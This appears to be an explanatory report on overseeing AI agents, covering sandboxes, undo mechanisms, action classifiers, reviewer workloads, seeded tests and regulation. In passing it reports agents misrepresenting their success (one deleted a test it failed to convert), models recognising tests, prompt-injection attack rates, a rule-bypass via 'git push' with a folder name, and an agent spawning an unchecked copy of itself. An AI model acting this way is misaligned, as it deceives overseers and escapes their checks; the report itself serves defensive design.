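A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can act without reaching outside systems. It can keep harm from spreading, but only if the isolation is real. In the four unauthorised-access incidents that Anthropic assessed, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the environment to the open internet.

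Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic response to this problem, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is similar to the hard blocks that Knight and Citigroup lacked, but the classifier has to judge the agent's behaviour rather than just compare two numbers, as a trading limit does.

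### What an undo can restore

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own state from the state of the world. A developer can always return the agent to an earlier point by cutting the later text from its context, but this doesn't unsend emails or restore files the agent has deleted.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly reversing a change in the world. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A backup of a customer list meets the first condition, but if the agent has emailed the list to a stranger, the third has already failed.

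They sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes.

| Class | What recovery involves | Tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing to restore | 333 | Act alone |
| Restorable | Putting back the recorded state | 31 | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | 18 | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 | Ask each time |
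| Irreversible | No recovery | 115 | Never act alone |

Among the 203 tools that change something, 57% are irreversible by this count. Anthropic found that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, but both figures can be right because agents may rarely call these tools. The labels are also uncertain. AI helped draft them, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, only 75 of the new ratings matched the original labels, while 67 put the tool in a class that was harder to undo.

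An agent can leak private data even when it appears only to be reading, since the address of a web page it requests can contain that data. Waghmare and Sufi replayed records of agents under attack and identified 29 runs in which they could link the attacker's success to a particular action. Requiring approval for changes but not for reads would have covered 18 of these actions. Treating web requests as possible leaks after an agent had read data would have covered all 29, and added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The replay does not show whether a person would have refused approval.

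Many actions can be reversed only if the software prepares beforehand. Once an agent has deleted a database, the information needed to rebuild it may be gone. *CoAgent* therefore divides each tool into three parts. The first saves whatever would be needed to undo the action, such as a copy of the database, the second performs the action, and the third can reverse it.

Other systems plan a series of corrections. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a task and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of the actions taken so a separate undo agent can revert them. A compensating action may not fully restore the earlier state. For example, cancelling a hotel booking can incur a fee. ASD (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, describes a case in which an AI assistant removed another customer from a gym's waiting list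 and could not reverse the change.

Undoing an old action can also destroy work that people have done since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited another paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the colleague's edit in all four versions of the test. A method that compared the saved copy with both later versions removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, this method left the file unchanged so that a person could resolve the conflict.

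*EvoUndo* (2026) tested the same problem on agents that modify their own supporting software. The system tried to undo one change while keeping a later, valid one. It succeeded in 81% of 300 trials when the changes affected different parts of the software, but in 44% when they affected the same part. The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more later work is likely to depend on it, so delay reduces r even when a perfect backup exists.

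Restoring an agent to an earlier point can even repeat the harm, because the agent may repeat an earlier request in a slightly different form, and the receiving system may treat it as new. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that the agent could then send a payment twice or grant a revoked permission again. To prevent this, the software has to record irreversible actions and their results outside the state it restores, and reuse those results instead of running the actions again. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey provided any way to roll back.

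*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing a rollback procedure and identifying the side effects it can't reverse before relying on it. Users also need to know about those effects. The rollback screen in *Task-State Governance* (2026) previews which steps the software will restore and marks those it can't, so that a user who clicks "undo" doesn't assume a payment has been reversed.

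## How should the methods be combined for AI agents?

The company with 100,000 actions a day has to use several methods at once, because an edit to a draft and a command that deletes a database need different treatment. Ten people can't sort or review that many actions, so software has to decide which treatment each one gets, using rules that people write in advance.

### Sorting the actions

The company can sort actions by five properties. Three of them correspond to factors in FINRA's July 2026 proposal on communications.

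| Property | What the company asks | Closest FINRA factor |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Can we restore the earlier state without anyone else's help? | None |
| Amount | How much could this action, or an hour of actions like it, cost? | None |
| Audience | How many people outside the company will it reach, and who are they? | Method of distribution, and whether the message targets a specific audience |
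| Novelty | Has this agent done this on this system before? | The firm's or broker's familiarity with the product |
| Record | How often have reviewers found fault with this agent's work of this kind? | Problems found in earlier reviews |

Reversibility wouldn't help FINRA distinguish between advertisements, because a firm can't undo any advertisement's effect on the investors who have seen it. Unlike a refund, an advertisement also has no dollar value of its own.

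An agent's record is harder to define than a broker's because a company can change the agent's model, instructions or tools overnight. Its past results are then poor evidence of what it will do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time. Good results in one class don't count towards authority in another, and some actions always need approval.

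### Six treatments

| Treatment | Actions it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute prohibition | Those no agent needs, or that would destroy the means of recovery | Deleting backups |
| Automatic limit | Those a number can settle | A refund above the price paid |
| Human approval | Rare ones that are irreversible and also large, public or new | An email to every customer |
| Delayed release | Those the company can cancel only before they leave its systems | A $400 refund, held for four hours |
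| Blocking classifier | Varied ones whose risk depends on context | A command on a live server |
| Later review | Those the company can undo | An edit to a document with a saved history |

Several methods can apply to one action. For example, an agent's proposed $400 refund for a $450 coat is within the limit, so the classifier checks whether the customer's complaint supports it. The payment then waits four hours, during which a reviewer can cancel it. In this design, the classifier checks every action that the prohibitions and limits allow, and reviewers can later sample any of those actions.

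A prohibition works best if the agent has no access to what it would need to break it. Rules that match the text of a command are easier to get around, even by accident. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that requires approval for commands beginning "git push", which send code to a shared repository. The same command with a folder name between the two words doesn't match the rule, so it runs without approval. Neither version would work for an agent without the repository's password. For web access, OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a short list of sites that its programming agent, Codex, can reach automatically and a block on one public text-sharing site.

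A refusal must also reach the software that carries out the action. Jarmak warns that an advisory review can record a rejection and still leave the agent free to proceed.

Some companies already sort actions in a similar way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three that use Claude Code. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, prohibit commands that delete a folder and its contents. One Nuro engineer also checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, checks each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, so they are better evidence of how firms sort actions than of how well the sorting works.

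### Who should write the rules?

The company could let each employee write rules for their own agents. Yan's August 2026 experiment also tested this. Its 113 participants supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of them unrequested. There were three groups, including the one that approved or refused every action.

For the second group, an AI model had already allowed eight of the actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

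| | Approve every action | Automatic sorting | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve every action. It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with automatic sorting, but Yan does not consider this second difference reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of approval requests but did not reliably save time, and all three groups felt about equally in control.

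The rules gave weak protection mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later. When the requests came, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Some of that gap comes from selection, because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't receive those requests. But selection can't explain all of it, because 60% of all unrequested actions still went ahead in the group with rules, including the actions that the rules allowed or blocked automatically in the count.

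Private information is the clearest case. None of the day's tasks required the assistant to read any, so a "never" rule would not have blocked them, though participants couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule. Only 10 of the 35 chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". Of the 23 who received a request to let the assistant read their private messages, 17 said yes.

Four broad categories may have given people little reason to commit to a firm answer. Yan also recruited extra participants only for the group with rules, to bring its size closer to that of the other groups. Among the participants recruited earlier, the gap between the group with rules and the group that approved everything was 25 points, although only 16 of them had written rules.

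Rules in plain language also need software to decide which actions they cover. Yan tested an AI model that sorted tools by reading their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it missed 14% of the forbidden tools and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Asking a person about the cases where the model was least certain lowered the miss rate only to 11%, because the model had assigned high confidence to most of its mistakes.

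Programmers who write their own rules often make them too broad. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or start other programs. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

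OpenAI had the same problem with its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users at the company allowed all commands beginning with "python". One user's settings let the agent start another copy of itself with its checks turned off.

Such rules can unintentionally defeat the company's design. Auto mode suspends the broadest ones, but narrower rules still let commands skip the classifier unless the user or the company changes a setting. A small central team should therefore write the prohibitions and limits, and employees should be able to add restrictions but not remove them. In Claude Code, an employee's exception can override some of the instructions the company gives the classifier, but not a prohibition in the company's centrally managed settings. Those prohibitions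 apply in every mode, even when prompts are off.

The team should also consider how much of its reviewers' time each "ask" rule would take. If a rule would produce 500 requests a day, the company should replace it with a limit or a prohibition, or let the classifier decide.

### How ten reviewers could spend the day

The ten reviewers have time for 3,000 ordinary reviews a day, at about 1.6 minutes each. Approvals should get more time, so this plan allows eight minutes for each, as long as five ordinary reviews take.

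| Work | Items per day | Ordinary reviews' worth of time |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of plans and irreversible actions | 100 | 500 |
| Actions the classifier flags | 1,009 | 1,009 |
| Random sample of high-risk actions it passes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Random sample of routine actions it passes | 491 | 491 |
| Total | 2,600 | 3,000 |

Reviewers can approve only about one in eight of the day's 800 or so irreversible actions, so the company should reserve approval for those that are also large, public or new to the agent. Many of the others would be ordinary emails to a single customer, which the classifier can check. One approval can also cover many actions if the agent submits a plan, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single requests.

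The high-risk sample covers about a quarter of the payments, deletions and live changes that the classifier passes. Reviewers should start with actions that are still on hold, because they can cancel those. The routine sample covers about one action in 194.

Suppose the ten harmful actions a day are all ones that the prohibitions and limits allow. One is among the 100 that need approval, five are among the other high-risk actions and four are routine. The classifier has a recall of 90%, and reviewers recognise 60% of the harmful actions they see, as Yan's first group did. If the classifier refers every flagged action to a reviewer, the average day looks like this:

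| What happens to a harmful action | Number per day |
|---|---|
| A reviewer refuses approval | 0.6 |
| The classifier flags it and a reviewer stops it | 4.9 |
| A reviewer finds it in a sample | 0.1 |
| A reviewer sees it in advance and lets it through | 3.6 |
| The classifier passes it and nobody finds it | 0.8 |

The company stops about 5.5 of the ten before they take effect. Reviewers' mistakes cause more than four times as many misses as the classifier's, so improving the handling of flagged actions would help more than improving the classifier.

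The samples take half of the reviewers' time and find a harmful action only about once in 13 days. They are still worth having because the company has no other regular evidence of what its classifier passes by mistake. They can also expose faults that repeat. If the classifier passed all 500 misdirected delivery notices, reviewers would have about a 79% chance of recognising the fault from the routine sample on the first day.

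### Should the classifier block or refer?

The company could have the classifier block flagged actions instead of referring them to reviewers. In the running example, this would stop about nine of the ten harmful actions, but it would also block about 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would refuse only about 60 of those if they made mistakes at the same rate as Yan's first group.

Blocking therefore stops 3.6 more harmful actions a day and wrongly refuses about 940 more harmless ones. If a harmful action does $10,000 of damage, blocking is the better choice as long as a wrong refusal costs less than about $38. A wrong refusal may cost the company only a few cents if a programming agent has to find another command, but refusing a legitimate refund could lose a customer.

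In the automatic condition of Yan's experiment, the model referred ten actions and blocked none. The ten included all seven unrequested actions and three of the 11 necessary ones. If the model had blocked all ten, it would have stopped every unrequested action instead of the 54% that participants stopped, but the assistant would have completed 73% of the necessary work instead of 97%. These figures are a rough guide at best, because they come from the model's decisions on only 18 scripted actions.

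Combining the methods can keep much of the benefit of both. A classifier blocks an action and tells the agent why, and a person is brought in only if the agent can't complete the task another way. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which a separate AI reviewer denied seven. The agent continued by a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

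If the same share of the company's flags came back to a person, reviewers would decide roughly 432 a day instead of 1,009. The company would stop about 7.5 harmful actions a day and free more than 500 reviews for other work. Seven denials are too few to establish that share. An agent's second route could also be harmful, so the classifier has to check it too.

The company should use this combination for most actions. When wrongly refusing a flagged action would hurt a customer, the company should send the action directly to a reviewer, along with the facts needed to decide, such as the price of the kettle.

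### When the assumptions fail

The next table compares referring every flag with blocking every flag under worse conditions. The combination would usually fall between the two.

| Case | Harmful actions per day | Stopped if reviewers decide | Stopped if the classifier blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 10 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Classifier's recall falls to 70% | 10 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| Reviewers stop only 14% of flagged harmful actions | 10 | 1.7 | 9.1 |
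| Ten times as many actions, same reviewers | 100 | 5.5 | 90 |

A fall in the classifier's recall would be hard to notice, because nearly all of its flags are false alarms and their number would only drop from 1,009 to 1,007. The high-risk sample would give the company some warning, since reviewers would find about seven harmful actions in it over 30 days instead of two or three. With numbers this small, the company might need a month or two to be confident that recall had fallen.

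If reviewers approve flagged actions as often as Anthropic's testers did, referral nearly stops working. This calculation assumes that reviewers can't release what the classifier blocks, so blocking is unaffected. In the combined design, reviewers can release some blocked actions, so the company would stop closer to six harmful actions than nine.

Tenfold growth would bring 10,090 flags a day. The ten reviewers could keep up with a tenth of the flags and a tenth of the approvals. If the rest went ahead unread, the reviewers would still stop five or six harmful actions a day, but there would be 100 harmful actions a day in total. If the rest waited, the backlog of flags would grow by about 9,000 a day. To bring flags back to 1,009 a day, the classifier's false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

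Blocking scales better because it is easier to add computing than reviewers. But ten harmful actions would still get through each day instead of one, so the company would need more reviewers and tighter limits on the damage each action can do.

### Two published designs

Claude Code and Codex both use a second AI model to review actions, and both let the agent look for a safer approach after a denial. They differ in what the model reviews and in what happens after repeated denials.

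| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the reviewing model | Most file reads and edits in the user's project, and commands covered by a narrow allow rule | Anything the agent can do inside its sandbox |
| Repeated denials | After three in a row or 20 in a session, it asks the user about further actions | After three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, it stops work on the request |
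| Override by the user | The user can clear many blocks by naming the exact action | The user can approve one retry of one action, which the reviewing model can refuse again |

In auto mode, Anthropic divides the classifier's rules into soft and hard denials. Soft denials cover destructive actions, such as overwriting a shared code history, which the classifier allows if the user specifically asks for them. Hard denials apply whatever the user says. The built-in one forbids sending private data outside the organisation, and companies can add their own. A user can still get around a hard denial by leaving auto mode or running the command personally. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a prohibition in the centrally managed settings, which the software checks before the classifier.

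Limits on repeated denials help catch an agent that keeps trying to do something the rules forbid, or a classifier that has misunderstood the task. At a false positive rate of 1%, three false alarms in a row would be very unlikely if each were independent, so three denials in a row usually mean that one of these problems has occurred. Twenty denials in a session could just mean that the session is long, since 2,000 harmless actions would produce about 20 false alarms. Codex's limit of ten in 50 avoids this problem because it is based on the recent rate. According to Anthropic, users can't change Claude Code's limits of three in a row and 20 in a session.

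The difference matters most when nobody is watching the agent. If Claude Code runs without a user to ask, it refuses the action that reached the limit but lets the agent keep working. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a stricter response, in which Codex stops working on the request. A company that runs agents overnight might rather lose a few hours of work than let an agent keep testing the limits until morning.

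Codex depends more on its sandbox, which by default confines the agent to one workspace with no network access. In OpenAI's illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, so the reviewing model had to judge only the other 720. A person would have received all 720 requests under manual approval, but received only three under Auto-review.

If a sandbox could contain the same share of the company's actions, the classifier would check 7,200 actions a day instead of 100,000. At the same false positive rate, it would raise about 72 false alarms a day instead of 1,000, although the rate would probably be higher because actions that leave a sandbox are more unusual. A sandbox suits programming better than customer service, where the agent mainly sends emails and payments to people outside the company.

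Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, and 99.3% of attempts to make an agent run malicious code or send data out. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. These tests cover only requests that reach Auto-review. An agent that hides its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox without making a request.

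In the test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs also tried hidden instructions on Codex. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results in August 2026.

Both products are designed for agents that one organisation controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the simplest, one organisation governs all the agents. In the next, several organisations share a platform under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority.

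The online shop can cap its own agent's refunds in all three settings. But if its agent orders 1,000 kettles from a supplier's agent, the shop can't make the supplier cancel. On a shared platform, the two companies could agree in advance that either side may cancel within four hours. On the open internet, the shop may not know who runs the other agent, so it should lower the order size that requires approval. The framework's main point is that an organisation loses control over some safeguards as its agents deal with more outsiders, so it has to decide whether to use agents in a setting before deciding how to review them.

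### What regulators ask for

FINRA takes a more restrictive approach than either product. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) covers the regulator's 2027 oversight report, published on December 7, 2026. FINRA suggests that brokerage firms give agents narrow access to their systems, keep detailed logs of what agents do, and make clear who has authority to shut them down. It also suggests keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments and account changes.

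Under that last suggestion, a brokerage firm would prohibit many actions that the online shop allows within limits. This is easier to defend for the brokerage, where one mistaken trade can cost far more than a kettle. The firm also avoids relying on a classifier or a tired reviewer, but it gives up the time agents could save on those tasks. These are suggested practices, so a firm could choose other safeguards if it can show they are reasonable.

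Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in the December 2025 edition of its report. A year later, a quarter of FINRA's member firms reported using generative AI, twice the previous share. FINRA still recommends approval in advance for some human work. The new report highlights the practice of having a principal approve every customer's subscription to private credit funds, whose investors may find it hard to withdraw their money.

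Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its government published in January 2026, is closer to the company's design. It advises organisations to limit what agents can access, to set checkpoints where a person must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to check whether human oversight remains effective as reviewers come to trust the agents. The framework is voluntary, and each organisation decides which actions are serious enough for a checkpoint.

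The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The shop's refund agent probably would not count as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it safely. The oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used.

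Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, so a company could meet it by combining limits, automated checks and later review. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two qualified people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These requirements were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. A company that plans to use agents for hiring therefore has about a year to make sure its reviewers can stop them. A stop button may not be enough, because the person responsible also has to notice the problem and have clear guidance on when to press the button, which Knight Capital's staff lacked.

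## How can an organisation tell whether its review works?

Reviewers at two companies could find the same number of harmful agent actions in a month, say six, even though one company has a far bigger problem.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 10 | 200 |
| Share that the log records | 100% | 50% |
| Share of those that reach a reviewer | 100% | 10% |
| Share of those that the reviewer recognises | 60% | 60% |
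| Harmful actions found | 6 | 6 |

To tell which case it is in, a company has to estimate the three percentages separately. It can check the log against outside records to see what is missing. It can check a random sample of the actions its filter passed to estimate the elusion rate (the share of those actions that are harmful), which helps show how many harmful actions never reach a reviewer. A seeded test measures how many harmful actions reviewers recognise among those they see.

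When a review finds no problems, the rates of problems found at other organisations can suggest whether that result is believable. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of software tests, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert.

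If a company's agents also did this in 2% of sessions, reviewers who recognised every case would have a 0.2% chance (0.98³⁰⁰) of finding none in a random sample of 300 sessions. Reviewers who recognised only 14% of cases would have a 43% chance of finding none. A company that finds none should therefore test its reviewers before concluding that its agents are unusually honest.

### Preparing a seeded test

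The simplest way to make a realistic test item is to alter one detail of a real action, such as changing an $80 refund to $800. The company can also adapt its own past incidents and other companies' published ones. Someone outside the review team should write the items, because reviewers would recognise their own.

Small flaws can reveal that an item is a test. If the invented refunds all have order numbers that don't exist, a reviewer who looks one up can reject it without judging the amount. The company can check for this by adding some harmless invented refunds. If reviewers reject those much more often than real harmless refunds, they are probably reacting to signs of a fake. Test results for automated monitors also depend on the choice of items. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* that one monitor missed under 1% of harmful actions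 in one version of a test and 23% in another.

The test must not cause the harm it imitates. In a test of pre-approval, the reviewer sees an ordinary request, but the software discards the action even if the reviewer approves it, much as Anthropic changed only the text of the prompt in its tester study. In a test of later review, the company should add the false entry to the reviewers' copy of the log and leave the original intact. Someone on duty needs a list of the test items so that they can step in if a reviewer catches one and starts to shut down an agent or call a customer. The company should also exclude these items from its count of real harm.

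Airports have long used a version of this method called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. These tests measure how many of the added weapons screeners catch, and give them practice at spotting something they may never see in a real bag.

Seeding too many harmful actions distorts the result. Reviewers in the running example see about nine harmful actions among 1,009 flags a day. Seeding twenty more a day would triple that number, and reviewers might become more alert than they are in normal work. Seeding one a day would hardly change the mix, but collecting 100 results would take about five months.

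### What does 14 out of 20 mean?

Suppose the company places 20 harmful items among its agents' proposed actions over a month. The classifier flags 18, and reviewers stop 14 of those, so the whole process catches 70%. Of the six it misses, the classifier fails to flag two and reviewers approve four. If the company had put the items straight into the reviewers' queue, it would have learned nothing about the classifier.

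With only 20 items, luck has a large effect. A standard way to calculate the range, the Wilson interval, uses the observed catch rate *c*, the number of items *n*, and *z*, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(c + z²/2n ± z√(c(1 − c)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With c = 0.7 and n = 20, this gives 0.67 ± 0.19, or 48% to 85%, so the company can't tell whether its process misses about half of such items or about one in seven.

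| Items caught | Catch rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 350 of 500 | 70% | 66% to 74% |

If the company catches ten of 20 the next month, the fall from 70% to 50% could easily be due to chance. Even catching all 20 would leave the true catch rate uncertain, because a process that catches 86% of items has about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row.

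The range assumes that the results are independent. Twenty copies of the same faulty refund would test little more than one copy would. A set of 20 items is also far too small to rank ten reviewers, since each would get only two.

The catch rate also depends on the mix of items. Suppose ten of the 20 were wrong refunds, of which the company caught nine, and ten were dangerous database commands, of which it caught five. If nine in ten real harmful actions were database commands and the rest were wrong refunds, the expected catch rate would be 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90%, or 54%, compared with 70% in the test.

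A seeded test does not measure how well reviewers would handle a failure that its author did not imagine. Before Citigroup's error in 2022, someone writing test orders might have thought of an extra zero, but probably not of a failed data feed that replaced a share price with −1. A company learns about such failures from random samples, customers' complaints and other companies' accidents, and can then add them to its next test.

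Testing an AI model is also difficult because the model may act differently if it recognises the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### Activity outside the log

Every review method fails on activity that never reaches the reviewer. Wall Street firms, for example, could not review the business messages that staff sent by text and WhatsApp on their own phones, because the firms kept no record of them. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million over such messages, and the bank agreed to pay $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets. In September 2022, the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms, and the CFTC announced more than $710 million against 11 institutions.

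The firms had rules against using these channels, but supervisors and senior executives were among those who broke them. A better word list or a larger sample would not have helped, because reviewers would still have searched only the recorded messages. The penalties were for failing to keep and supervise records, so they don't show how much other misconduct the missing messages contained.

In its 2007 guidance, FINRA had already told firms to give staff a clear list of permitted channels and state that all others were prohibited. Some firms blocked outside email services on their networks, and FINRA advised them to test periodically that the block worked. If a firm let staff use personal devices for business, FINRA suggested requiring a detailed justification and renewing the approval each year.

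The same measures suit AI agents. An employee might run an agent from a personal account, or a developer might connect one to a live system without switching on its logging. The company can publish a list of approved agents and refuse system passwords to any others. It should then test the block by trying to connect an unapproved agent.

An organisation can also compare its log with records that someone else keeps. Suppose the online shop's payment provider lists 2,150 refunds for a week, while the shop's records show 2,000 by agents and 100 by staff. The shop has to find out who or what made the other 50. Cloud computing bills and the history of a code repository allow similar comparisons. These checks work best for actions that leave a trace elsewhere, so they may miss an agent that only read private files.

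Gaps also occur within official systems. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month classifier gap related to known chemical and biological threats. A classifier produces no flags for things it isn't checking, and a manager could easily mistake the lack of flags for good conduct. The company can guard against this by sending each classifier the same known bad item every hour and raising an alarm if no flag appears. A flag would show only that the classifier was running, since it could be tuned to catch that one item.

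Preparing material for an outsider can also expose gaps. While assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search for unauthorised access had left out. The wider search that followed found all four known incidents again, so they served as an accidental seeded test. Four out of four is encouraging, but by the Wilson formula it is consistent with a catch rate as low as 51%. All four incidents also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so the search might do worse on other kinds of incident.

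### Signs that review is failing

A company can watch for trouble between tests with records it already has. None of the signs below proves that reviewers are missing harm.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Growing backlog | A brief surge in activity | Age of the oldest unread item |
| Decisions within seconds | Short, clear requests | Share of decisions made faster than anyone could read the item |
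| Approval rate near 100% | Nearly all requests are harmless | How often reviewers refuse seeded items |
| Flags closed without action | Most flags are false alarms | A second reviewer's opinion of closed flags |

Even a small shortfall in review capacity soon causes long delays. If 1,009 flags arrive each day and reviewers close 900, they will have 2,180 unread after 20 days, and a new flag will wait more than two days. A four-hour hold on a suspicious refund would expire before anyone reviewed it. One failure Reid and colleagues examine is oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. If a manager orders the team to clear the queue by Friday, reviewers may do so by making careless decisions.

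Average review times can hide carelessness. A reviewer who approves nine plans in ten seconds each, then leaves a tenth open for 80 minutes over lunch, averages just over eight minutes. The company allows eight minutes for each approval, so the average looks fine. Just reading a 500-word plan takes about two minutes, so the company should count the decisions made in less time than that.

A reviewer who approves everything is more suspicious if the actions were flagged than if they were chosen at random. If the ten reviewers in the running example share the flagged actions equally, each one sees about nine harmful actions in ten days. A reviewer who recognises 60% of harmful actions would have less than a 1% chance of approving every flagged action in that time.

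Nearly all flags in the running example are false alarms, so reviewers should close most of them without action. The warning signs of inattention are dozens of flags closed in the same minute, or the same reason pasted into every record. Rereading closed flags is a slow way to find mistakes, because reviewers in the example wrongly clear only 3.6 harmful actions a day among nearly 1,000 harmless ones. A second reviewer would have to read about 800 closed flags for a 95% chance of finding a harmful action. A seeded test measures reviewers' attention with much less work.

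### Independent reviewers

FINRA's rules on records help an organisation show that a review took place. A firm must record each review and be able to show that its reviewers have enough knowledge, experience and training. A supervisor who delegates the reading remains responsible for it, and the delegate needs a procedure for passing on regulatory problems. The firm should also check that reviewers read as much, as often and as soon as it requires.

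Nobody may review their own messages unless the firm's size or structure leaves no reasonable alternative, such as when the owner works alone. A broker who has hidden a complaint has a reason to approve the email that hides it. Someone who made an honest mistake may repeat it when rereading the message.

When one AI model checks another, the second problem is the more obvious one. Two copies of a model may misunderstand a command in the same way, even though they have no shared career to protect. A different model may help, but models from different developers can still learn similar mistakes from similar training data. The checker also needs enough information to judge the action, and the agent must not be able to change the checker's instructions or settings.

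A company can measure how independent its checkers are by comparing which seeded items each one misses. Suppose two models each miss ten items out of 100. If their errors are independent, about one item should be missed by both, so together they would catch about 99. If eight of the items they miss are the same, together they catch only 92, two more than either model alone.

People and models can share weaknesses too. Anthropic's human testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that its classifier missed. They would have refused about 16 if their decisions had been independent of the classifier's. Some dangerous commands were evidently hard for both to recognise, so multiplying the two miss rates would make the combination look safer than it was.

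Two independent checks can also help estimate how many harmful actions both missed. Suppose the classifier finds 20 harmful actions, a separate search of the same log finds 15, and ten appear in both lists. The search found half of the classifier's 20, so if it found half of all harmful actions, the total is 15 ÷ 0.5, or 30. Together the checks found 25, so they missed about five. If both tend to miss the same kinds of action, this estimate is too low.

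Using one model to monitor another is now typical, and frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can judge whether an organisation has enough evidence for its claims. Anthropic argued in its August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (behaviour by its models that conflicts with their developers' intentions) was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that this was correct. But they thought the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, rather than safeguards or alignment training.

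They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the risk is low because the models have limited capabilities, a good safety record is poor evidence that the monitoring works. A more capable model could then pose a much higher risk under the same monitoring.

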